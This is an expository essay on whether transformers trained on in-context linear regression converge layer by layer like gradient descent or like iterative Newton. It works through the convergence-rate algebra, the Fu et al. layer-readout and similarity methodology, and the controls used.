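# Do transformers solve in-context regression like Newton's method or like gradient descent? The evidence from layer-by-layer convergence rates

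## The regression task, the two solvers and the claim in dispute

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The network receives some input-output pairs and a new input, then produces the missing output. Large language models are the best-known example. Given a few French words with their English translations, such a model will translate the next French word. It is hard to study on words how a network fits a new function in a single pass, so several research groups have used linear regression, the fitting of a linear relation to data. There the correct answer has a formula, and several procedures for computing it are well known. The question is which of these procedures, if any, the network's successive layers resemble. The two main candidates are gradient descent (GD) and a Newton iteration for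 inverting a matrix.

### The prompt and the network

The standard form of the task comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each prompt, they drew a weight vector w and inputs x₁, x₂, …, each a list of d = 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. They computed every label as y = wᵀx, the sum of the 20 input numbers weighted by w, without noise. The prompt is the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ followed by a new input, and the network has to predict that input's label. Since w changes from prompt to prompt, the network has to infer what it needs to know about w from the pairs.

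At each of 500,000 training steps, the researchers generated 64 fresh prompts, measured the squared error of the network's prediction after every prefix (one example, two examples and so on) and adjusted the weights to reduce it. Training therefore covered 32 million different vectors w. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes such a set-up as a way of learning a learning algorithm from data. The outer level of learning, which sets the network's weights, is a form of gradient descent, and nobody disputes this. The dispute is about the inner level, the procedure that fits a single prompt while the weights stay fixed.

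Garg and colleagues measured the trained network's error as 0.02 after 20 examples, the point at which an exact solver recovers w perfectly, and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would have left an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors also did about as well as the original. The network must therefore have learned some general procedure for regression.

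The network was a GPT-2-family transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Each input and each label in the prompt has its own position, and each position has a vector of 256 numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector computed at one position with "key" vectors computed at that position and the earlier ones, then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In the usual design, a function called softmax first turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

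Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This additive design is one reason to compare transformers with iterative solvers, since the stream could hold a provisional answer and each layer could add a correction to it.

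### Least squares and the shape of the error

Write the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the w that minimizes the squared error ½‖y − Xw‖². With fewer than 20 examples many vectors fit perfectly, and OLS then takes the shortest of them. The solution has a closed form:

w_OLS = S⁺Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX.

S is the Gram matrix, a d × d table of how the input coordinates vary together across the examples. It doesn't depend on the labels. S⁺ is the inverse of S, or its pseudo-inverse if no inverse exists. The factor Xᵀy is a single sum over the examples, so nearly all the computation goes into computing S⁺.

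Trained transformers are known to end up close to OLS. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a 16-layer model with several textbook predictors on eight-dimensional problems. For almost any number of examples, the model's predictions differed from those of OLS by a squared error of less than 0.01, and with fewer than eight examples they followed the shortest-vector solution. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the model moved to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and is the optimal predictor in that case. But GD and the Newton iteration both approach OLS if they run long enough, so the final predictions cannot show which method a transformer resembles. The evidence has to come from how the predictions change from layer to layer.

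How hard it is to descend to the OLS solution depends on the eigenvalues of S, as a two-dimensional example shows. The squared error, plotted as a height above the plane of vectors w, forms a bowl with the OLS solution at the bottom. The eigenvectors of S give the bowl's axes, and the eigenvalues give its curvature along each axis. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the bowl is round and the steepest way down leads straight to the bottom from any starting point. If they are 100 and 1, the bowl is a trough whose contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide. From most points on its wall, the steepest way down crosses the trough with hardly any movement along it.

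The condition number κ measures this stretching. It is the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the smallest, or by the smallest positive eigenvalue if S has no inverse. The essay *Why Momentum Really Works* explains that GD with a well-chosen step size converges in one step when κ = 1, the ideal case, and more slowly as κ grows. The bowl can be stretched even when the inputs come from a perfectly round distribution. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, chance alone typically gives S a condition number in the tens. S, which belongs to one prompt, is therefore worth distinguishing from Σ, the covariance matrix of the distribution that produced the inputs.

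### The two update rules

GD starts from w = 0 and repeats

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy).

The bracket is the gradient of the squared error, which points in the direction where the error rises fastest. The step size η sets how far to move against it. A fixed η must be small enough for the steepest axis of the bowl, because too large a step would overshoot there and diverge. In the example with eigenvalues 100 and 1, a step size of 0.01 removes all of the error along the steep axis in one step, but only one per cent along the shallow axis.

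Iterative Newton, also known as the Newton–Schulz iteration, works on the inverse of S and turns to the labels only to read off an answer:

M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy.

M is a running estimate of the inverse of S. It starts as αS for a small positive number α, and each round multiplies it by a correction that depends on how far MS still is from the identity matrix. In one dimension, if S is 4, its inverse is 0.25, and starting from M = 0.1 the rule gives 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. It divides using only multiplication and subtraction, which a transformer layer is reasonably well equipped to perform. The relative error falls from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003, each figure the square of the one before. *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022) gives the matrix version: after k steps the remaining error is the initial error raised to the power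 2ᵏ, and the method converges if the initial error matrix has a spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) below one.

GD is a first-order method because each step uses only the slope of the error at the current point. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which is how the slope changes. The textbook Newton step, as the lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization* define it, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and so moves to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. In linear regression the error is exactly quadratic and its Hessian is S. One exact Newton step therefore reaches the OLS solution from any starting point, but it requires the inverse of S, which was the original difficulty. Iterative Newton spreads that inversion over many rounds. It counts as second-order because each round improves an estimate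 of the inverse curvature.

Both rules use S and Xᵀy, but they keep different information between steps. In 20 dimensions, GD keeps a vector of 20 numbers, whereas iterative Newton keeps a matrix of 400 numbers. A network that ran the Newton rule would have to hold that matrix, or the results of applying it to the inputs, in its residual stream.

### One layer, one gradient step

In late 2022, two groups separately arrived at the idea that transformers run GD internally. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform a GD step on one example with a constant number of layers. Their construction chains nine elementary operations (copying, multiplying, adding), each of which takes one layer. This gives a loose upper bound on the depth needed; a 12-layer network that followed the construction exactly would complete only one GD step. They also trained networks of different depths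 and compared each with textbook predictors. One-layer networks came closest to a single GD step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those of eight or more matched OLS.

A much tighter construction appeared a month later, from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They removed the softmax, which leaves what the literature calls linear attention, and put each input and its label together in one position. Suppose GD starts from w = 0 and takes one step. The new weight vector is η times the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

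η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx).

This has exactly the form of a linear attention head. The keys are the example inputs, the query is the new input, and the values are the labels. The head sums the values, weighting each by the match between its key and the query. The same layer subtracts from each example's label the part that the step has fitted. The next layer performs a regression step on the remainder, so K layers perform K steps.

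A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training produces them. The evidence that it does is strong for a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one GD step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the GD step went wrong in the same way.

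The evidence for deeper networks was less clear from the start. Trained networks with several linear-attention layers generally beat the same number of plain GD steps, and the researchers could match them only with GD++, a modified rule that also transforms the inputs. When inputs and labels were in separate positions, as in the task of Garg and colleagues, a two-layer network matched one GD step rather than two, apparently because the first layer was used to combine each input with its label.

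Later arguments often depend on which of two hypotheses is meant. The broad one, which von Oswald and colleagues state formally, is that the forward pass carries out some gradient-based optimization of a loss built from the prompt. The narrow one is that each layer carries out one plain GD step. Only the narrow hypothesis leads to a firm prediction about speed, namely that a 12-layer network should get no further than 12 steps of GD.

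### The challenge from second-order methods

In October 2023, Fu, Chen and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested that prediction in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They took the 12-layer softmax network and training set-up of Garg and colleagues and extracted a prediction from every layer. They reported that the middle layers converge at a similar rate to iterative Newton, while GD needs exponentially more steps to match each further layer. They concluded that the network approximates a second-order method, but did not claim that it runs iterative Newton in particular, since other methods that use curvature converge at a similar rate.

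The two sides had mostly studied different kinds of model. The match between trained weights and the gradient-descent construction was found in a single layer of linear attention, whereas the Newton comparison used a deep network with softmax and feed-forward parts and examined only its predictions. Both findings can be true, but together they do not support the general claim that a transformer layer performs one plain step of gradient descent.

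The answer matters to research on learned optimization, in which training produces a network that itself runs an optimization procedure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for candidates that score well on an objective represented inside it, and a mesa-optimizer if it is also a learned model. On their account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be settled from behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, and the label is somewhat plausible for a layer that follows the gradient of a squared error. It fits less easily if the layers approximate the inverse of S and multiply by it, which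 looks more like evaluating a formula than searching. Regression is a good place to study the problem because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms in advance and compare them with a network small enough to take apart. They can then test how much about the network's internal structure can be inferred from a convergence rate, which is behavioural evidence.

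## What the step counts of each solver imply

The claim that GD needs exponentially more steps than the network depends on how fast GD and iterative Newton converge. A few lines of algebra give both rates and show that the two methods are more closely related than one would expect from the labels "first-order" and "second-order".

### One series, built at two speeds

Take GD first, and write α for its step size. Because Xᵀy equals S times w_OLS, the gradient Sw − Xᵀy is the same thing as S(w − w_OLS). Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error by I − αS, where I is the identity matrix. After t steps from w = 0,

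w_OLS − wₜ = (I − αS)ᵗ w_OLS.

Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, this means that a fraction (1 − αλ)ᵗ of the solution is still missing.

For iterative Newton, the quantity to follow is the residual I − MS, which each update squares. Suppose the iteration starts from M₀ = αI. The residual is then I − αS at the start and (I − αS) to the power 2ᵏ after k steps. Since the Newton weights are MXᵀy = MS w_OLS,

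w_OLS − wₖ = (I − αS)^(2ᵏ) w_OLS.

This is the formula for GD with t = 2ᵏ, so with the same α, k Newton steps produce exactly the same weight vector as 2ᵏ GD steps for any prompt. For example, ten Newton steps give the same weights as 1,024 GD steps.

The reason is that both methods sum the same series. *Solving Time of Least Square Systems in Sigma-Pi Unit Networks* (Courrieu, 2008) proves that after k Newton steps from this start, M is α times the sum of the first 2ᵏ terms of I + B + B² + …, where B = I − αS. GD applies the same sum to Xᵀy but adds one term per step, whereas Newton doubles the number of terms. Similarly, 3¹⁰²⁴ can be computed with 1,023 multiplications or by squaring ten times. Newton needs more memory because squaring requires the whole matrix.

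The shortcut saves steps, but each step takes more computation. Pan and Schreiber, in *An Improved Newton Iteration for the Generalized Inverse of a Matrix*, count two matrix multiplications per Newton step and recommend the method mainly for parallel computers. In 20 dimensions, those two matrix multiplications require about 16,000 multiplications of numbers, while a GD step requires about 400 once S is known. "Exponentially faster" therefore refers to the number of successive steps. This is the right measure for a transformer because its layers run one after another, while each layer does many multiplications in parallel.

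### A problem with two eigenvalues

The step counts in this example and in the table below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published measurements. Let S have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so that κ = 100, and let α = 1. This is a smaller version of the earlier trough. GD clears the error in the steep direction in one step but needs 688 steps to reduce the error in the shallow direction to 0.001 of its initial size. Newton needs 10, because 2⁹ = 512 is less than 688 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is more. If the smaller eigenvalue is 0.0001 instead, κ is a hundred times larger. GD then needs about 69,000 steps, roughly a hundred times as many as before, while Newton needs 17, only seven more.

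For a target error ε, GD with this step size takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps. Newton takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε). Fu and colleagues quote these rates, up to constants. From here on, "second-order rate" means a step count that grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), whatever mechanism produces it.

A better choice of α changes little. *Acceleration Methods* (d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor, 2021) gives the best fixed step size for GD as 2/(λmax + λmin), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. This roughly halves the GD count in the example, to 346, and so saves Newton one step. Courrieu tested the Newton count with the same α on random matrices with condition numbers between 64 and about a million. In every test, Newton took log₂ κ + 3 iterations to bring every entry of the residual below a millionth.

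### Two matches, largely one finding

If each layer of a trained network advances by c Newton iterations, the number of GD steps needed to match the network must grow by a factor of 2ᶜ with each layer. For c = 3, which is about what Fu and colleagues reported for the middle layers, the factor is eight. So if the number of matching Newton steps grows linearly with depth, we can infer that the number of matching GD steps grows exponentially, without comparing the network with GD directly.

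In the appendix to their paper, Fu and colleagues compared iterative Newton with GD directly, with no transformer involved, and found the same exponential trend. A table in their conference slides gives the relation as an equation, with Newton's step count as the logarithm of GD's. The line and the exponential curve are therefore largely the same result, expressed in Newton steps and in GD steps, although the paper presents them as two pieces of evidence.

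That result is evidence against the narrow gradient-descent hypothesis, which predicts that the layers advance through GD's iterations at an even pace. But it is evidence only about pace. When Newton starts from αI, GD makes each of the same predictions at some later step, so comparing predictions cannot show which method produced them. All that counts against GD itself is that the transformer has too few layers to take that many steps. Any mechanism that multiplied its progress by a constant factor per layer would also fit the result.

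### The start used in the experiments

Fu and colleagues started from M₀ = αS rather than αI, which lets M converge even with fewer than 20 examples. S then has no inverse, because some directions have no data. In those directions the Newton rule reduces to M ← 2M, so M would grow forever if it started from αI. In exact arithmetic this growth would not affect the predictions, since Xᵀy has no component there. With αS, M starts at zero in those directions and converges to the pseudo-inverse.

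The price is a slower beginning. The first residual is now I − αS², and after k steps the error is

(I − αS²)^(2ᵏ) w_OLS.

Squaring S squares its eigenvalues and therefore its condition number. The example with κ = 100 now takes 17 Newton steps instead of 10, as many as the example with κ = 10,000 took before. That example now takes 30. For this reason, Pan and Schreiber put the first phase of the iteration at about 2 log₂ κ steps, and *Hierarchical Matrix Approximations of Hessians Arising in Inverse Problems Governed by PDEs* (2020) gives the total as 2 log κ + log log(1/ε). Both formulas include a factor of two that the notation O(log κ) omits.

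With this start, k Newton steps are equivalent to 2ᵏ steps of GD on the squared length of the original gradient, rather than on the original objective. In the slowest direction, they make about as much progress as 2ᵏ/κ ordinary GD steps. That number still doubles with every Newton step, so the exponential trend still follows from the linear one.

The two solvers spread the remaining error differently over the directions. Take λmax = 1 and α = 1. Seven GD steps and six Newton steps from αS both leave about half of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 0.1. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.3, GD leaves 8 per cent and Newton leaves 0.2 per cent. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.03, GD leaves 81 per cent and Newton leaves 94 per cent. Newton from αS is therefore ahead of GD in the direction with the larger eigenvalue but behind it in the one with the smaller eigenvalue, and a sufficiently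 fine comparison of predictions could in principle detect this.

Fu and colleagues give α as 2/‖SSᵀ‖₂, which equals 2/λmax², in both the paper and their slides. With this value, the iteration never fits the direction in which the inputs vary most, which is that of the largest eigenvalue. The first residual in that direction is 1 − 2 = −1, and each step squares the residual, so it equals 1 from then on. M is therefore zero in that direction after one step and stays zero. Pan and Schreiber require α to be strictly below this value, and *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also excludes the endpoint. Newton's predictions did approach OLS in the published experiments, so the code presumably used a smaller α than the text gives.

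The slip probably does not affect the conclusions, but it draws attention to an arbitrary element in the step counts. Halving α adds about one Newton step in every slow direction, so the number of Newton steps that matches a particular layer depends partly on the experimenter's choice of α. The increase in that number from one layer to the next depends on α much less.

### Warm-up and the doubling of digits

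Newton's step count has two terms because the method converges in two phases. In the example with κ = 100 and a start from αI, the share of the solution recovered in the slow direction starts at 1 per cent and rises to 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72, 92, 99.4 and 99.997 per cent over the next ten steps. For the first six or seven steps, the share roughly doubles each time while most of the error remains. This warm-up accounts for the log κ term. Each step squares the error, so once the error is well below one, the number of correct digits roughly doubles per step. This second phase accounts for the log log(1/ε) term.

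The second phase takes few steps at the accuracies that matter here. Newton's method needs between three and four steps to reduce the relative error from one half to a thousandth, and one more to reduce it to a millionth. The squared error that Garg and colleagues measured after 40 examples corresponds to a typical relative error of about 2.4 per cent, which Newton's method reaches from 50 per cent in two to three steps. If one layer is equivalent to about three Newton steps, the whole visible part of the second phase fits into a single layer.

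A 12-layer experiment on this task therefore covers mostly the warm-up. It can test whether the number of layers grows with log κ or with κ, but it provides little evidence about log log(1/ε), because testing that would require the network to reach much smaller errors. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the network's rate as O(log log(1/ε)), arguing that κ is about 1 in well-conditioned problems. In their main experiments, that is true of the covariance matrix Σ but not of a prompt's Gram matrix S, whose condition number rises sharply when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

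In Courrieu's measurements, the iteration took about 17 steps on average with 16 examples and 10 with 32, for 16-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly from an interval around zero and α set from the trace of S. The required accuracy was the same, so the difference comes from the warm-up. Within a single prompt, too, directions with large eigenvalues finish their warm-up before the others. An error curve averaged over directions and prompts therefore mixes the warm-up with the doubling of digits, and a bend in the curve does not reliably show that the doubling has begun.

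Rounding can also interfere with the second phase. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) shows experimentally that further Newton–Schulz steps do not necessarily improve the inverse in finite precision. The experiments use a matrix whose condition number is about 10⁸ after its eigenvalues are shifted slightly.

The length of the warm-up also depends on the variant of Newton's method. Pan and Schreiber multiply each new M by a factor between 1 and 2, which halves the number of warm-up steps, and a better starting matrix halves it again if S is invertible. Giannou and colleagues describe a family of iterations that raise the residual to the n-th power at each step instead of squaring it. One step of the eighth-order method is equivalent to three Newton steps. A network that gained three Newton steps per layer would therefore match the eighth-order method at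 one step per layer, so the slope of a straight-line match does not identify the algorithm.

### Faster methods that use only gradients

GD with a fixed step size is a weak representative of first-order methods, and d'Aspremont and colleagues show how much other methods can improve on it. If a method builds its t-th estimate from the starting point and a weighted sum of the gradients seen so far, its error is P(S) times the initial error, where P is a polynomial of degree at most t with P(0) = 1. Fixed-step GD uses P(λ) = (1 − αλ)ᵗ, which puts all t roots at 1/α. It therefore removes error very thoroughly at eigenvalues near 1/α but poorly near the ends of the eigenvalue range.

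Chebyshev iteration spreads the roots over the range from λmin to λmax in the pattern that minimizes the largest remaining error. Each step adds a momentum term, a multiple of the previous movement, to a gradient step. The error shrinks by a factor of about (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, so the number of steps grows with √κ instead of κ. The method requires λmin and λmax in advance. This would not be a great obstacle for a trained network, because its training data all come from one distribution and its weights could store coefficients suited to the typical range.

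Conjugate gradient (CG) needs no such knowledge. At each step it finds the weights with the lowest squared error in the space spanned by Xᵀy, SXᵀy, S²Xᵀy and so on, as *Polynomial Preconditioning for Gradient Methods* (2023) explains. In effect, it chooses the best polynomial for each prompt. *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives its step count as of order √κ log(1/ε). *Lectures on optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, in exact arithmetic, CG reaches the exact solution within d steps, where d is the dimension. This is because S has at most d different eigenvalues, and a polynomial of degree d can have a root at each of them. CG therefore needs only two steps for the problem with two eigenvalues, which took GD 688 steps.

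The following table gives the calculated number of steps that guarantees an error of 0.001 or less in every direction for a 20-dimensional problem in exact arithmetic.

| Method | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GD, step size 1/λmax | 688 | about 69,000 |
| GD, best fixed step size | 346 | about 34,500 |
| Chebyshev iteration | 38 | 381 |
| CG | at most 20 | at most 20 |
| Newton from αI, α = 1/λmax | 10 | 17 |
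| Newton from αS, α = 1/λmax² | 17 | 30 |

In so few dimensions, a solver with a second-order convergence rate doesn't necessarily finish first. On the harder problem, conjugate gradient needs fewer steps than Newton's method does with the initialization that Fu and colleagues chose.

Fu and colleagues cite lower bounds by Nemirovski and Yudin and by Arjevani and co-authors, showing that gradient-based methods need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), and infer that the network must use second-order information. d'Aspremont and colleagues give a precise version of the lower bound. For any first-order method and any number of steps N, if the dimension is at least N + 1, there is a quadratic problem on which the method does no better than the worst-case guarantee of Chebyshev iteration.

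In 20 dimensions the condition holds for up to 19 steps, so the bound applies to 12 layers that perform one gradient step each. With κ = 100, such a network would leave at least 18 per cent of the error on the hardest problem. But in 20 dimensions the bound cannot be used for arbitrarily small errors, because CG has no error left after 20 steps.

The bound also applies to the hardest problem, but the prompts in the main experiments are random and often fairly easy. For 40 Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, the standard large-dimension estimate of κ is 34. At that value, Chebyshev iteration needs 13 steps to guarantee an error of 2.4 per cent, the accuracy of Garg's network, while GD with its best fixed step size needs more than 60. A 12-layer network that carried out one accelerated gradient step per layer would come close to the observed accuracy on long prompts. Final accuracy on such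 data is therefore strong evidence against plain GD but only weak evidence against first-order methods as a class. Stronger evidence against the class has to come from harder prompts and from direct comparisons with CG, which Fu and colleagues found to converge more slowly per step than the network does per layer.

The lower bounds count multiplications by S, and a first-order method performs one per step. They restrict a network with a given number of layers only if each layer is also limited to one such multiplication.

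## How a transformer layer is assigned an iteration count

Transformer layers have no step numbers, so to compare them with a solver's iterations, researchers have to read a prediction from each layer and decide which iteration it resembles most. *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, first version) sets out a procedure for this, and its conclusions about convergence rates depend on that procedure.

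### From a frozen network to a step number

The researchers first trained the 12-layer network in the usual way, scoring only the output of the last layer. Then they froze all its weights and trained a new readout for each layer. A layer readout is a linear map that turns the 256 numbers at the new input's position into one prediction:

ŷ = uᵀh + v.

Here h is the hidden state after the layer, u is a list of 256 weights and v is a constant. The readouts were trained to predict the true label, so the training did not favour any particular solver. With one readout at each depth, there were 12 predictors.

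The researchers next collected each layer's predictions after every number of examples from 1 to 40. They ran iterative Newton and GD on the same prompts and recorded their predictions after various numbers of steps. They then computed the similarity between every layer and every recorded step, and plotted the results as a heatmap of layers against steps. A layer's best-matching step is the one most similar to it.

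### Similarity of errors and of induced weights

Fu and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. For the first, let e(A) be the list of 40 errors (prediction minus label) that a predictor A makes on one prompt as the number of examples grows from 1 to 40. The similarity of errors between predictors A and B is

SimE(A, B) = average over prompts of e(A)·e(B) / (‖e(A)‖ ‖e(B)‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles.

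The second measure compares weight vectors. A solver has one, but a transformer only gives answers, so the researchers fitted a vector to those answers, as Akyürek and colleagues had done before them. They held the first t examples fixed, asked for predictions on many more than 20 new inputs, and computed

w̃ₜ = (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀỹ,

where the rows of X̃ are the new inputs and ỹ lists the predictor's own answers. This is the weight vector that best reproduces the predictor's behaviour. Any part of the behaviour that is not linear in the new input drops out. The similarity of induced weights is

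SimW(A, B) = average over prompts and over t of cos(w̃ₜ(A), w̃ₜ(B)).

The two measures disagree most about the first layers. Layers 1 and 2 have an error similarity of 0.92 with one Newton step, but their induced weights have a similarity of about zero with those of any Newton step. The error similarity is high mainly because two predictors that have learned almost nothing make nearly the same errors. Both output values near zero, so their errors are close to minus the labels.

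Error similarity is fairly high even between a useless predictor and a perfect one, because with fewer than 20 examples no method can determine all of w, so every method shares some unavoidable error. For this task, the similarity between exact OLS and a predictor that always answers zero is about 0.49. Fu and colleagues measured 0.51 between the first layer and solvers that had run for many steps. In practice, similarity therefore ranges from about 0.5 to 1.

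An exact solver has zero error with 20 or more examples, so those prompts contribute nothing to the product e(A)·e(B). For the late layers, error similarity therefore mostly reflects predictions from fewer than 20 examples, where S has no inverse. Comparing induced weights instead gives every context length the same influence.

Both measures use a cosine, which ignores size. If one predictor's errors are ten times another's at every position, their similarity is still 1. This matters most for induced weights. When S is a multiple of the identity, GD moves straight towards the OLS solution, so its weight vector has the same direction as that solution after the first step, even if the step covers only 1 per cent of the distance. Error similarity is less vulnerable because the unavoidable errors at short contexts set a scale, so a predictor whose errors at 30 examples are too large relative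 to its errors at five gets a lower score.

Still, a cosine alone cannot establish a convergence rate, because the rate concerns the size of the error. Fu and colleagues therefore also plotted each layer's squared error against the number of examples, next to the curves of the best-matching Newton steps, and the two sets of curves look much alike. Fu and colleagues also report the same trends with induced weights as with errors, but both measures use a cosine, so their agreement cannot establish the size of the error.

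### What the maximum can and cannot tell

The researchers pair each layer afterwards with the Newton step that matches it best, because nothing in the network ties a layer to a particular step. A best match always exists, however poor, so the evidence has to come from how close the matches are and how the step numbers are spaced. By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues fixed the pairing in advance by comparing K layers with K steps of GD. Their comparison could fail, and it did for plain GD in deeper networks.

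In the last layers, the maximum similarity barely distinguishes the two solvers. At layer 12, the highest similarity of errors is 0.994 with Newton and 0.987 with GD. The order reverses for similarity of induced weights, which peaks at 0.974 with Newton and 0.978 with GD. We would expect such small differences if the network and both solvers all end up close to OLS.

The step numbers would rise with depth for almost any two methods that start near zero and approach the same solution, so their spacing is more informative than the rise itself. The researchers matched each layer separately, without requiring the step numbers to rise evenly, so an even rise is a finding about the network.

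Some of the step numbers are quite uncertain, however. For layer 8, the error similarity is 0.988 at every Newton step from 16 to 19, and 0.982 at every GD step count tested between 400 and 1,000. The uncertainty of three Newton steps is about as large as the progress that Fu and colleagues attribute to a whole layer. Some earlier layers have sharper peaks. For layer 4, the similarity is 0.923 at the fifth Newton step and 0.916 at the fourth and sixth. A plot of only the best-matching step doesn't show how sharp each peak is.

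### What a trained readout may add

A readout trained on the labels will use anything in the hidden state that helps predict them, whether or not the network has computed an answer from it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that similar readouts in language models test how accessible a prediction is, but do not by themselves identify the layers that compute it.

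In linear regression, a trained readout could make a first-order method look faster than it is. Suppose a hidden state separately stores the predictions from the vectors Xᵀy, SXᵀy and S²Xᵀy. Plain GD combines them with coefficients that follow from its step size. Training a readout would instead find the coefficients that minimize average error, and Chebyshev iteration is faster than GD precisely because its coefficients are well chosen. The speedup would then be attributed to the layer even though it came from the readout. This effect is limited because the readout uses the same coefficients for every prompt and cannot multiply by S again.

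A linear readout can also miss information in the hidden state. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a quantity from a hidden state, to recover Xᵀy and the OLS weights from their own transformer. A two-layer probe recovered both more accurately than a linear one. A layer may therefore have made more progress than its linear readout shows, in which case its assigned iteration count is too low.

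Giving the readout fewer parameters reduces its influence. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) applied the network's own final decoder to every intermediate layer and fitted only a scale and a shift to its output. They fitted these two numbers for each task on ten further labelled points, whereas Fu and colleagues trained 257 numbers per layer. They tested a 12-layer transformer and a 24-layer Mamba, a network that processes its input recurrently instead of using attention. On linear regression, both networks improved with depth. After the first few layers, the fitted scale was close to one and the shift close to zero, so the decoder needed hardly any correction.

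This is good evidence that the improvement over layers is real and not caused by retraining. But Grazzi and colleagues compared their networks only with GD and GD++, so we can't tell from their result how much the Newton step numbers would change with a simpler readout.

Another check is to measure how accurate a probe is without the network. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) fits linear probes to each layer of a transformer and also to the raw inputs, which it treats as layer zero. Only the accuracy beyond the layer-zero baseline can come from the network's own computation.

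### The LSTM control

As a control, Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a prompt one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each item to the next. It had 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters, against 9.5 million for the transformer, and was trained on the same task in the same way. A readout trained on the LSTM's first layer predicted as well as the complete network, so retraining readouts does not automatically make predictions improve from layer to layer. The LSTM's smaller size probably does not explain this result, since preliminary experiments suggested that a larger one would behave in much the same way.

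The LSTM is a weaker control than it appears, though, because it differs from the transformer in more than whether its predictions improve layer by layer. It predicted much less accurately, with an error close to that of Newton's method after five steps, so its later layers held less information for a readout to extract. It also updates its memory at every item in the prompt, so even its first layer can perform dozens of updates in sequence. If an LSTM learned an iterative method, the iterations would probably run along the prompt rather than through the layers. A transformer with random weights and trained readouts would be a closer control.

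In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues described the mechanism as specific to transformers. Grazzi and colleagues found steady improvement in Mamba too, which counts against this claim, at least for progress over layers.

### Step sizes, grids and the range of layers

The step size affects how many GD steps match a layer. Fu and colleagues used a fixed step size, which has to be small enough for GD to converge on the prompt where S has the largest eigenvalue. For Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the standard large-dimension estimate of that eigenvalue is 45 with five examples and about 117 with 40. A step size that is just small enough for 40 examples is therefore 2.6 times smaller than five examples require. If the same step size is used for all context lengths, GD is slower on short prompts than it needs to be.

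This inflates the totals, so a claim that a layer equals 400 steps of GD rather than 200 deserves little weight. It affects the exponential trend less. If the count grows eightfold from one layer to the next, dividing every count by two or three leaves the growth eightfold.

The choice of steps to test also matters. The published heatmaps include every Newton step from 1 to 23, but for GD they include only step 1 and then every fiftieth step up to 1,300, or every hundredth up to 3,000 on ill-conditioned data. The gap between GD steps 1 and 50 affects the early layers. Layer 4 has an error similarity of 0.770 with one GD step, 0.831 with 50 and 0.795 with 100, so its true peak probably lies in that gap. Comparing 0.831 with Newton's 0.923 would therefore be unfair to GD. Fu and colleagues also drew a heatmap with GD's steps on a logarithmic scale, which is better suited to a count that grows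 exponentially.

The upper limit on the number of steps affects the iteration counts assigned to late layers. The error similarity between layer 12 and GD stays at 0.986 or 0.987 from 900 steps to the limit of 1,300, so the best-matching step in this range is close to arbitrary. A higher limit might have produced a larger count. The similarity between Newton's method and the same layer peaks at step 21 and then falls slightly, so the limit did not determine Newton's count.

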